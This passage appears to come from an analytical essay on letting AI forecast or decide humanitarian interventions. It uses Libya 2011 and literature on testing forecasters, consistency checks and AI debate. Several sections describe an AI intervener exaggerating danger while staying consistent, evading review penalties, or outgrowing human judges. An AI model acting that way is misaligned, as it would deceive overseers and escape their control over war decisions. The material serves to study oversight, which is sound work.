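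Goldfarb and Lindsay see a particular risk in automation where goals are clear but data are poor, because a machine may then pursue its goal using bad predictions. Their example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians by mistake. Much better forecasts would reduce this risk, so their argument for relying on people is weakest when the aim is clear and the forecasts are excellent.

Even this aim is less clear than it looks. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to respond to good predictions by changing the problem. A regime that expected an intervention if it shot civilians might starve them or drive them over the border instead. The intervener would have to decide whether that counted as the same wrong, and how long the killing must stop for.

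The definition may also be too narrow, as Helal argues. He adds that an intervention can harm people in countries the intervener never enters. After the intervention in Libya, arms and fighters from there fed an insurgency in Mali. NATO had gone beyond its mandate to protect civilians by making regime change its goal, and many influential governments then rejected calls to protect civilians in Syria. An intervener that looked only at killings inside Libya would have missed any Syrian deaths that resulted.

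Such harms count under proportionality even on the narrow definition. The intervener could therefore forecast separately whether the killing will stop, how many people will die in later fighting and whether the state will collapse. Outsiders could score these forecasts more easily than a single forecast of a "good outcome". But the intervener would still have to decide how heavily to weigh the collapse against the lives saved.

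Renic proposes measuring success against a just peace. He cites Michael Walzer, who holds that a war's aims must include restoring the peaceful status quo, and Brian Orend, who adds respect for the rights and traditions of the defeated. Renic accepts that some will find these obligations too weak and others too demanding. Walzer's standard also fits humanitarian intervention badly when the regime is doing the killing, since restoring the previous order could put the killers back in charge.

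If nobody can derive the right peace from forecasts, the people who will live under it have a strong claim to choose it. Renic's remarks about the dignity of the Vietnamese suggest a similar view. An excellent forecaster might predict how the Vietnamese would vote on the two plans, but that prediction would not give them the chance to vote.

### Limited strikes that escalate

Renic expects some readers to reply that no government will let AI decide whether to start a full-scale war. He therefore also considers limited force, such as a no-fly zone, a missile strike or a raid. Theorists of limited force hold that states should avoid strikes that are likely to grow into open war.

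A small difference in probability can decide whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose a strike would save 5,000 people and kill 100 civilians, but might start a war that would kill 50,000. Each death caused again counts as much as seven prevented. If the chance of war is 1 percent, the weighted harm is 700 plus 3,500, or 4,200, and the strike is proportionate. If the chance is 2 percent, the harm is 7,700 and it isn't. Hardly anyone could tell these two chances apart by intuition, so a reliable forecaster would be especially valuable here.

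Renic accepts that AI might predict an opponent's response better, and that a system without rage or panic might help prevent escalation. But he objects that the people using it may have an "action bias", a tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better, like goalkeepers who dive for a penalty instead of standing still. A system that keeps offering options could strengthen this bias. Renic cites reports that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that marks people as targets for bombing, spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. He acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

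More accurate forecasts wouldn't cure this bias, and might make it worse if people stopped questioning a system that was usually right. An AI that decided alone would have no human operators to rush, but it might have a similar bias. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes 21 simulated nuclear crises played by three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent of them. The models used tactical nuclear weapons less often and rarely started a full-scale nuclear war. These figures don't show whether human leaders would have been more restrained.

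Escalation can also result from misunderstanding. Erskine and Miller point out that states interpret each other's behaviour by assuming that human fear and restraint lie behind it. In a scenario that Ashley Deeks wrote for their second collection, an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot as a warning, which contributes to a war. Conversely, a regime facing an AI intervener might misread the machine. Better foresight could help the intervener anticipate this and choose clearer signals, though the regime would still have to believe them.

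### Those who expect AI to help

Other contributors are more hopeful. According to Erskine and Miller, the philosopher Karina Vold thinks AI could help commanders by narrowing their options, improving their mental picture of a situation and offsetting the effects of fatigue. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises an article from the first collection whose authors think AI could help leaders work out an opponent's motives in a nuclear crisis. They want it to complement human judgement, not replace it.

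Vold and Renic could both be right, because AI might help commanders get better at comparing plans while they lose the habit of asking whether to carry out any of them. Erskine and Jenny Davis see a similar danger for governments, arguing that reliance on AI could make a state worse at learning and less responsive to criticism from abroad. An intervener with better forecasts would still need that criticism, because other states may be objecting to its values rather than its predictions.

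One of Renic's three closing recommendations is to see war as it is, with dilemmas that no algorithm will solve. This goes with what he calls a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight has limits and that force can't remedy every injustice. It is good advice for the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey. But a well-calibrated intervener that lowered its forecasts out of humility would make them less accurate. If it cut a correct estimate of 0.8 to 0.6, it would stay out of an intervention that was in fact proportionate, and 100,000 people would die. It would have more reason to be humble about its values, because a record of successful forecasts can't show that they are right.

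He also wants governments to leave time for deliberation, even if this makes their decisions less efficient. He compares highly optimised decision-making to the "just in time" supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. During a massacre, though, more people die while governments deliberate.

He also recommends testing decision-making systems to find the points at which people lose the ability, or the inclination, to overrule the machine. If the intervener were an AI, people outside it would need the power to refuse an intervention, even if the AI's forecasts were much better than theirs.

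## Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for judging forecasts of harm, applied to Libya in 2011

To have the power to refuse an intervention, outsiders need a way to examine the intervener's forecasts. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed an institution for this after the United States announced in 2002 that it would act against threats before they had fully formed. They argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that preventive force can be justified only within an institution that holds both supporters and opponents of using force accountable for their predictions.

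### The scheme step by step

A state may propose preventive force if someone is planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. Before attacking, it signs a contract with a diverse group of states and presents its evidence to the UN Security Council. It also agrees that an impartial body will evaluate, after the war, how accurate its claims were and whether the war was proportionate.

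An intervener found to have used force without justification owes compensation and, if it is occupying the country, loses most of its say over how to run it. If it is found to have assessed the danger accurately and acted proportionately, it has performed a "public service for the world", in the proposal's words (quoted in Banta 2018, *Grasping neither war nor peace*). States that refused to help may then have to pay for reconstruction or take over peacekeeping.

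A strong state might sign and then refuse to pay. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane suggest placing assets in escrow before the war, as the United States and Iran did in 1981 to settle their hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto the findings about its own war. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes pass with nine members in favor and cannot be vetoed.

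If a veto blocks the war itself, the intervener can take its case to a coalition of democratic states that conducts its own reviews. Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of this step. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they prefer to let a state choose in advance which other states may intervene without the Council's approval if certain well-defined events occur. Fabre (2024), in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, would keep the Council's monopoly on authorising force but have a separate body judge whether force is warranted. She would also have failures to intervene reviewed.

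Under the UN Charter, a state that fights in self-defence reports to the Security Council on its own conduct, and an unfavourable report has no consequences. In one version of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, an impartial body writes the report and must address both the facts and whether the intervener's justification was reasonable. These two tests roughly correspond to fact-relative and evidence-relative judgements. Buchanan and Keohane apply both to Iraq, noting that nine months after the invasion the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to believe it did.

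Powerful states might see little reason to sign, but Buchanan argues, according to Banta, that they need credibility and allies, and that weaker states would join to restrain them. Allies can also save a state a lot of money. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the later war in Iraq.

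The contract could also help distinguish honest states from bluffing ones. Suppose the penalty for a bad review is $100 billion. An honest state with a 0.9 chance of passing the review expects to lose $10 billion by signing, while a bluffing state with a 0.3 chance expects to lose $70 billion. But this works only if honest states are more likely to pass the review than bluffing ones.

### Lee's objection and the reply

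The philosopher Steven Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, objects that a justification for preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected, and he thinks Buchanan and Keohane don't show this. According to Banta, Lee found their mechanisms ingenious and thought the scheme was strongest in dealing with consequences.

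In their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane called Lee's critique "probing and fair minded" but still argued that the right institutional process could justify preventive force. According to Banta, they also argued that the institution could help keep wars proportionate, even wars that topple a regime. This argument addresses consequences, which were not Lee's main worry. Better procedures can reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but they can't make a target liable to attack, just as a court's procedures can't make a defendant guilty.

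Banta also describes an argument from Buchanan's later work that answers Lee more directly. Buchanan holds that a state that wrongfully imposes a dire risk on others can be a legitimate target of self-defence. If so, the state is liable because of something it is already doing, and reviewers would need evidence of that conduct as well as a forecast of where it will lead.

Lee's objection is weaker for Libya, because the regime had already killed civilians by March 2011. Banta notes that critics, including Lee, thought many of the examples of preventive war in this debate were really humanitarian interventions or other familiar uses of force, and Libya fits that description. The regime was arguably liable for what it had done, but the case for acting immediately depended on a forecast of what it would do next.

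Banta's own complaint is that the scheme wouldn't make wars turn out better. He imagines a 2003 invasion of Iraq that satisfied it, with confirmed weapons, a democratic coalition and an American promise to accept the review. By one rule of thumb, an occupier needs 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, or about 500,000 in Iraq. Banta thinks the United States would still have sent too few, because announcing a force of that size would have made the war look like a conquest. The prospect of a review can encourage planners to forecast honestly without making them better at forecasting. An intervener that already forecasts well would mainly need the encouragement to be honest.

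### What people predicted about Benghazi

Protests against the Libyan ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, began in Benghazi, the country's second-largest city, on 15 February 2011. A month later rebels held the city and Gaddafi's forces were preparing to attack it. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

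Much of the evidence came from Gaddafi's own words. He ordered his troops to "cleanse Libya house by house" and show "no mercy", and he called his opponents rats and cockroaches. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, thinks nobody had announced an intention to commit crimes against humanity so clearly since Rwanda. Britain's representative at the UN cited the threats to explain his vote. The next day President Barack Obama said that "many thousands could die", as quoted in The Nation's *The UK’s Devastating New Report on NATO’s Regime-Change War in Libya* (2016). Lord Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, later told MPs that a massacre had seemed "more than likely", according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*.

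None of these statements could be scored. "Could die" is true even if the chance is 5 percent, and "more than likely" might mean 55 percent or 95. For the scheme to work, the contract would have to require forecasts such as "a 60 percent chance that regime forces will kill at least 1,000 unarmed people in Benghazi within a month of entering it".

It was also easier to predict an assault than a massacre. A British government memorandum to the Foreign Affairs Committee stated that the regime was preparing to assault Benghazi, which seems to have been true. If the chance of an assault was 0.95 and the chance that a massacre would follow an assault was 0.3, the chance of a massacre was only about 0.29. Reviewers could see from Gaddafi's army that an assault was likely, but whether a massacre would follow depended on what his soldiers would do in the city.

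In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee, a committee of British MPs, published its report, *Libya*. According to The Nation, it concluded that the government had acted without accurate intelligence and had failed to see that "the threat to civilians was overstated". The government replied in November that its actions had "undoubtedly" saved civilian lives and that Gaddafi had "the means and motivation to carry out his threats", as The New Arab reported in *Britain on the defensive over 'failed Libya intervention'*. Means and motivation make a massacre possible, but they don't establish how likely it was. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a desire to protect civilians had driven the policy at first, according to the committee's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016).

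The political scientist Alan Kuperman is the best-known sceptic about the massacre. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Lessons from Libya*, maintains that the uprising was armed from the start and that Gaddafi didn't target civilians. In *A Humanitarian Success?*, he points to Misurata, a city of 400,000, where 257 people died in the first two months of the war and only 3 percent of the wounded were women. Troops firing at random would have hit many more women. He adds that the regime had committed no bloodbaths in the cities it recaptured. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that Gaddafi meant armed rebels when he spoke of "rats" and "cockroaches". One quotation in Jeangène Vilmer's own list fits this reading, since it threatens "any Libyan who takes arms against Libya" with execution.

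Jeangène Vilmer agrees that some early reports, such as those of genocide, deserved scepticism, but he argues that the regime killed hundreds of civilians on 21 February alone and that at least 1,000 people had died by the eve of the intervention. The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (2016) also criticised the MPs for underestimating the danger to civilians.

Kuperman and Jeangène Vilmer disagree even about how many people had already died. Kuperman estimates that without the intervention the whole war would have lasted five weeks and killed about 1,000 people, 400 of them in Benghazi and the east. Jeangène Vilmer estimates that at least that many died in the first month alone. Neither would be an obvious choice to conduct an impartial review. Jeangène Vilmer was advising the French foreign ministry when he wrote his article, and France had pushed for the intervention,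 while Kuperman had publicly committed himself to the opposite view.

Whether the intervention was proportionate depends heavily on whose estimate of the lives saved is right. Suppose the intervention was certain to work, and each civilian it killed counted as much as seven deaths prevented. It could then proportionately kill at most 57 civilians if it saved 400 people, but more than 1,400 if it saved 10,000.

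### Reviewing a massacre that didn't happen

Buchanan and Keohane wrote soon after the invasion of Iraq, when the disputed claim was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An invasion makes a claim like that easier to check, because inspectors can then search the country. The intervention in Libya made the forecast of a massacre in Benghazi harder to check, because it kept Gaddafi's forces out of the city. We would expect to see no massacre whether the intervention prevented one or none was ever going to happen.

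This gives the intervener an advantage over its opponents in any review. Its supporters may warn of a massacre if nobody uses force, while its opponents warn that force will do great harm.

| Warning | If someone uses force | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| There will be a massacre without force | Nobody can check it directly | Events test it |
| Force will do great harm | Events largely test it | Nobody can check it directly |

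An intervener that exaggerates the danger and then acts on its forecast is unlikely to be proved wrong. Opponents who exaggerate the harm the intervention will do are much more likely to be proved wrong, because investigators can count the people it kills.

The review could also encourage interveners to wait too long. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in The Point's *Libya and the Left*, observed that presidents get more credit for stopping atrocities after they have begun. An impartial body would have a similar difficulty, since an intervener could prove its case only by letting the first thousand people die in Benghazi. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge a related trade-off in a note on the 1930s. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

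Reviewers would still have indirect evidence, such as captured orders, officers' testimony and the regime's conduct elsewhere. To illustrate how much indirect evidence might change their estimate, suppose they begin with a 30 percent chance that the regime would have carried out a massacre. They think a regime planning a massacre would make threats like Gaddafi's 90 percent of the time, and a regime that only wanted the rebels to surrender would make them 60 percent of the time. The threats then raise the chance of a massacre only to 39 percent, because both kinds of regime make them so often.

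The reviewers next consider the cities that the regime had retaken without a bloodbath. One reviewer thinks a regime planning a massacre in Benghazi would have shown that much restraint elsewhere only 30 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a regime with no such plan. His or her estimate of the chance of a massacre falls to 0.18. Another reviewer thinks Benghazi was a special case because it was the rebels' stronghold, and that a regime planning a massacre there would have been restrained elsewhere 80 percent of the time. Her estimate is 0.36, although both reviewers accept the same facts.

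The evidence from Misurata has a further weakness, because foreign aircraft began bombing about a month into the two months that Kuperman's figure covers. Kuperman assumes that the low death toll reflects the regime's choices, but fear of the bombing may have kept it down.

Reviewers can more easily establish whether a forecast was reasonable than whether it was right. They can check what intelligence was available to officials, whether officials compared Gaddafi's threats with his army's behaviour, and whether anyone argued against the forecast. The Foreign Affairs Committee's complaint about intelligence was partly about whether the forecast was reasonable. Alison Pargeter, an expert on Libya who was sceptical about the predicted massacre, told the committee that it had been difficult to know exactly what was happening on the ground. That counts against anyone who was certain in March 2011,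 including those who were certain there would be no massacre.

Even a judgement of reasonableness can be unfair if reviewers rely on evidence that emerged later. The Independent's *Are our MPs really saying we should have left the citizens of Libya to their fate?* called the committee's report an example of "the wisdom of hindsight". Under the scheme, the state presents its evidence to the Security Council before it attacks, so reviewers would at least have a dated record of what it knew.

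### If the intervener is an AI

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about states, so applying their scheme to an AI is an inference. Suppose that in March 2011 an AI able to order an intervention itself had estimated a 95% chance of a massacre in Benghazi.

The intervener could file its forecast as easily as a state could, and probably in more detail. It could also deposit a sealed list of things investigators should find if the forecast was right, such as which units had orders to shoot prisoners and the date they were due to enter the city. Investigators could check this list even though the massacre never happened. A wrong list would count against the forecast, while a correct one would support it without proving it, because Gaddafi might still have called off the massacre.

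Presenting the evidence would be harder. A state with secret intelligence can show it to a few trusted reviewers, who can judge it much as the state's own analysts did. An AI might share all its evidence and the reviewers might still be unable to judge its forecast. If the 0.95 came from faint patterns in millions of phone records and satellite images, they could confirm that the AI had correctly located a column of tanks, but not that the patterns together justified 0.95. Roscini's requirement that a system give its grounds wouldn't solve this, because the reviewers might be unable to tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one.

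In their later article, Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution must be reasonably transparent to those who hold it to account. They rate the Security Council poorly on this standard because it conducts its most important negotiations in secret. An AI could fail the same standard even if nothing about it were secret.

When only the intervener can assess the evidence, the intervener and its reviewers can properly reach different conclusions. Suppose an intervention is certain to work and is proportionate only if the chance of a massacre is above 0.7. The reviewers' own reading of the evidence gives 0.2. They think there is an even chance that the AI's figure of 0.95 is trustworthy, and if it isn't, they will rely on their own. Their estimate should then be

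0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575,

so they should refuse. They should agree only if they put the chance that the AI's forecast is trustworthy above two thirds. The AI may be fully justified by its own evidence, and the states may be equally justified in stopping it.

A refusal would test the AI's forecast if nobody intervened, because Gaddafi's forces would then either carry out the massacre or not. But confirming the forecast would mean letting people be massacred. The AI would build its record on massacres mainly from the warnings that states ignored.

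Penalties for opponents are meant to discourage careless vetoes, but they are dangerous here because they could also punish reasonable ones. If the states refused at 0.575 and a massacre followed, their refusal would have been justified by their evidence even though it turned out to be mistaken. Punishing them would teach other states to approve whatever the AI proposed. Fabre's reviews of failures to intervene carry the same danger, unless the reviewers ask only whether the refusal was reasonable.

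Penalties for the intervener have a different problem. Suppose an intervener gains g by exaggerating, reviewers catch it with probability d, and the penalty then costs it s. The threat of a penalty deters it only if

d × s > g.

When reviewers can't follow the evidence, d falls. If they catch one exaggeration in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the intervener gains by exaggerating. s may also be lower for an AI, because it has no voters or treasury to worry about. If a company or government controls the AI, reviewers can fine the controller, and escrow would work as it does for states. An AI that acts on its own might not care about money at all, including money in escrow.

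The AI might still care about being allowed to intervene again, so reviewers could suspend that permission. But they could enforce the suspension only if the AI still needed something that states control, such as aircraft, bases or computing power. Banta describes a similar worry about powerful states. Tuck and Rengger, two critics of such schemes, doubt that the institution could bind those states without something close to a world sovereign behind it. Buchanan answered that even strong states need allies, but this wouldn't apply to an AI that could fight without any.

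States might also need the intervening AI to carry out the review. Investigators in Libya would have to search the regime's archives, match reports of deaths and estimate what its army would have done in Benghazi. If they used the AI for this, it would be judging its own forecast. Treating the vote on the findings as procedural removes a permanent member's veto, but no voting rule can make the review independent if the only usable estimate of deaths without the intervention comes from the AI.

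A second AI from another developer would be a better choice, but if both had learned from the same records, they might agree because they shared the same mistakes. People working without either system could still check whether a written order was genuine or whether the dead had been armed, but they would probably be slower and less certain, and might disagree as widely as Kuperman and Jeangène Vilmer.

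## Tests of forecasters: what a judge who knows less can establish

In the Benghazi example, the reviewers thought the AI's forecast had an even chance of being trustworthy, but they needed that chance to be above two in three before they could agree to an intervention. The obvious way to raise it is to look at the AI's past forecasts. Economists have studied how much a tester can learn from such a record about a forecaster who knows, or pretends to know, more than she does. Many of their results are discouraging, but all of them rest on assumptions that a tester can sometimes avoid.

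A good calibration record proves little by itself, because a forecaster can earn one by looking up how often the event has happened in the past (the base rate) and giving that figure as his forecast every time.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

He may not even need the number. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simple test that compares a forecaster's average forecast with how often the event happened, and a way for someone who knows nothing to pass it. He starts by saying 0.5. After that he says 1 whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events so far, and 0 whenever they add up to more. Over five crises, this might happen:

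| Crisis | Forecast | Mass killing? | Sum of forecasts | Mass killings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | no | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 2.5 | 2 |

The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 crises his average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the actual frequency, whatever happens. His forecasts are still useless, since three of the four he made with certainty were wrong.

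He would fail a proper calibration test, because it separately checks each probability he states, and the killings he called certain never happened. Any fixed forecasting rule can fail this test, since the events might happen exactly when the rule gives them a probability below 0.5. But in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass it in the long run if he picks his forecasts partly at random. The events then can't contradict his forecasts every time, because they can't depend on a number he hasn't drawn yet.

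In 2003 Sandroni showed that the problem isn't peculiar to calibration. As Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, summarise his result, if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, then someone who knows nothing can also concoct forecasts that are likely to pass, whatever happens. That result covered testers with limited data. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to testers who can go on collecting data for ever. If a true expert passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability of at least

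1 − ε − δ,

where δ can be as small as he likes. If true experts are sure of a 95 percent chance of passing, he can have a 94.9 percent chance.

The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. If a lottery decides the events and he knows its probabilities, he can announce them and pass the test 95 percent of the time, as a true expert would. Because he can do this for every lottery, the minimax theorem, a result in game theory, implies that he can do almost as well without knowing the lottery if he may randomise. There is a single method of drawing forecasts at random that passes about 95 percent of the time against every possible sequence of events.

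This depends on three assumptions. A true expert must be likely to pass whatever the true probabilities are. The tester must judge only by the events and the forecasts that the forecaster actually made. The forecaster must know the test, or at least the probability that the tester will choose each of several tests.

Requiring a certain Brier score violates the first assumption. Suppose the tester accepts only forecasters who score below 0.15. If the events were as unpredictable as coin tosses, a true expert would say 0.5 every time, score 0.25 and be rejected. An ignorant forecaster couldn't predict coin tosses either, so he can't be sure of meeting the requirement. The theorem therefore doesn't make the AI systems' contest results worthless. A low score on hard questions is evidence of knowledge about questions of that kind, though good calibration alone is not.

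The theorem weakens one argument for Buchanan and Keohane's contract, that a large penalty would deter bluffing states but not honest ones. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, under their assumptions, ignorant forecasters would sign any contract that informed experts would sign, however severe the penalty. If true experts fail the test up to 5 percent of the time, a $100 billion penalty costs them up to $5 billion on average. An ignorant forecaster can keep his expected loss only slightly above that, and raising the penalty tenfold raises both losses tenfold. Buchanan and Keohane's reviewers would also examine documents and question officials, which makes their review harder to cheat than a test of forecasts alone.

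### What a tester can change

A tester can require a forecaster to give a complete theory at the outset, including what he would predict after every possible turn of events. She can then use predictions about things that haven't happened to help decide whether to reject the theory. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, showed that a test of complete theories can pass true experts without being open to this kind of manipulation. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids this assumption.

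An AI could meet this demand more easily than a person, by giving the testers a frozen copy of itself and letting them ask what it would predict after any imagined series of events. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), also by Olszewski and Sandroni, shows that if any theory is allowed, no test that passes true experts can reliably expose an ignorant strategist within a number of periods fixed in advance. Testers have only a few dozen humanitarian interventions to examine, and a test might need more than that.

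The tester can also restrict the theories she considers. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that works when the order of events carries no information, as with balls drawn from an urn of unknown composition. Pomatto (2021) studies testers who begin with an agreed set of candidate theories, which nobody has for wars. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the tester knew the events were independent and had the same probability each time, she could work out that probability from the data and wouldn't need an expert.

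Keeping the test secret helps more. No single strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every reasonable test, so one who doesn't know which test to expect can't prepare for it. Secrecy would be awkward for reviewers of an intervention, because anyone who faces a penalty has a fair claim to know the rules. Reviewers could publish the standard and keep the questions secret, as examiners do, but this helps only if knowing the standard isn't enough to game it.

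Limits on computing power may also help the judge, because some strategies for passing a test without knowledge may take too much calculation to carry out. These limits help little if the forecaster is a very advanced AI.

### Two forecasters instead of one

The most useful change is to test two forecasters against each other. An ignorant forecaster tested alone can pass whatever happens, but he cannot do so against a rival who knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows those probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time, without requiring predictions about events that never happen.

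A judge can compare two forecasters by multiplying the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened. Suppose thirty events each have a true chance of 0.8, and 24 of them happen. One forecaster said 0.8 every time and the other said 0.5. The first forecaster's product is about 320 times as large, which leaves little doubt about who knew more. If the second had said 0.75, the ratio would be only about 1.2. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes this limit: either the test identifies the informed expert, or the two experts' forecasts are close to each other. Close forecasts usually lead to the same decision, but forecasts of 0.72 and 0.68 lead to different ones if an intervention requires a probability above 0.7.

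Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. This test exposes a forecaster who always states the base rate. In the earlier example of ten crises, he would give every intervention a 0.4 chance of success and be perfectly calibrated on his own. But interventions would succeed 85 percent of the time when his rival said 0.85 and 10 percent when she said 0.1, so his 0.4 would be wrong in both groups.

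Competition between experts can also make contracts work. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and colleagues, 2019) describes a contract that only informed experts accept, even if it depends on a single event. It exploits each expert's uncertainty about how much the others know. Such a contract could suit a decision about one intervention, but someone has to observe the event, and if the intervention goes ahead, nobody will observe what would have happened without it.

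These comparisons also assume that one of the forecasters is right. If two AI systems are both wrong about how a regime will react, the test favours the one that is less wrong.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

A judge can spot some errors before any of the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, where they propose such checks for AI systems too capable for people to mark their answers.

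Suppose an AI puts the chance that a regime's troops will enter a city at 0.9, the chance of a massacre if they do at 0.5, and the chance that they will both enter and carry out a massacre at 0.75. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.45. Reviewers who know nothing about the regime can therefore see that at least one of the three figures is wrong, but they can't tell which. If the threshold for intervening is 0.7, an intervention that is certain to work would meet it if the chance of a massacre is 0.75 but not if it is 0.45.

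Superhuman systems make such mistakes too. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine much stronger than any person, on positions without pawns, where turning or mirroring the board should not affect the evaluation. In 0.6 percent of 200,000 positions, doing so changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In one game the engine recommended a move that cut its own estimate of its winning chances from 68 percent to zero. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of between three and about seven, so a better forecaster would presumably also make fewer such mistakes, but still make some.

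Language models used to fail much simpler checks. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in about 11 percent of cases. By late 2025, most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) correctly handled events that exclude or contain one another. Checks on simple pairs of questions will therefore catch fewer errors than they did, and reviewers will need harder checks.

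Consistency may be a sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check and measured how much a bettor could profit from the contradictions. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, for example, someone can bet against both and be sure of a profit. More consistent models generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but some other checks were almost no help in predicting accuracy. Part of the correlation may exist because better models are better at both consistency and accuracy.

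A forecaster can also pass the consistency checks without being accurate. Answering "50 percent" to every question satisfies several of them. When Paleka and colleagues repaired a model's contradictory forecasts, the model became more consistent on the checks they had used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate. An AI could deliberately exaggerate the danger and remain perfectly consistent by answering every question as if the regime were slightly more brutal than it is.

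Neither study tested causal forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to them, though it constrains them only weakly. Suppose an AI gives a 0.3 chance that nobody intervenes and a massacre follows, a 0.1 chance that nobody intervenes and no massacre follows, and a 0.6 chance that somebody intervenes. Its probability of a massacre if everyone were made to stay out must then lie between 0.3 and 0.9, because these figures don't determine what would happen without intervention in the cases where somebody would have intervened. Answers of 0.35 and 0.85 are both consistent with the figures, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on proportionality.

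### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that one debater could point out a lie the judge would have missed, making honesty the better way to win. Two AIs could argue over whether a regime's troops had orders to kill civilians, each attacking the other's evidence.

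Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 68 people who judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19. In debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, it slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer against people who had started out right, only about half of them stayed right. An intervener that presents its own case with nobody to oppose it is in much the same position as that adviser. (The comparison is a little unfair to a good forecaster, because the adviser argued for the truth only half of the time.)

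*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement among people judging unfamiliar science, whose accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Their initial accuracy was below chance partly because the questions were chosen so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several judges did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When panels that weren't diverse deliberated, judges in an initially correct minority abandoned their answers more often than judges in an initially mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so a review panel that deliberates should probably be diverse.

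Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though chance might explain the drop. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people did better than the people they imitated.

Despite these gains, a judge who is right 70 percent of the time isn't good enough for most decisions about war. Suppose 30 percent of an intervener's warnings of massacres are true, and the judge is right about 70 percent of the true warnings and 70 percent of the false ones. Out of every hundred warnings, he then accepts 21 true ones and 21 false ones, so only half of the warnings he accepts are true. He may not realise this, because the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment remained overconfident after the debates, though less so than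 after hearing one adviser.

The experiments also used questions with known answers. A debate about Benghazi could establish what Gaddafi's orders were, but it would be much harder for either side to prove what his soldiers would have done. The gap between judge and debaters may also be far larger than in these studies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared methods of supervision. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues cite other work in which debaters trained to win learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

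The better an AI's record, the less reason a judge has to go against it in any particular case, including one where he should. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge an AI they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

### An accurate forecaster that lies once

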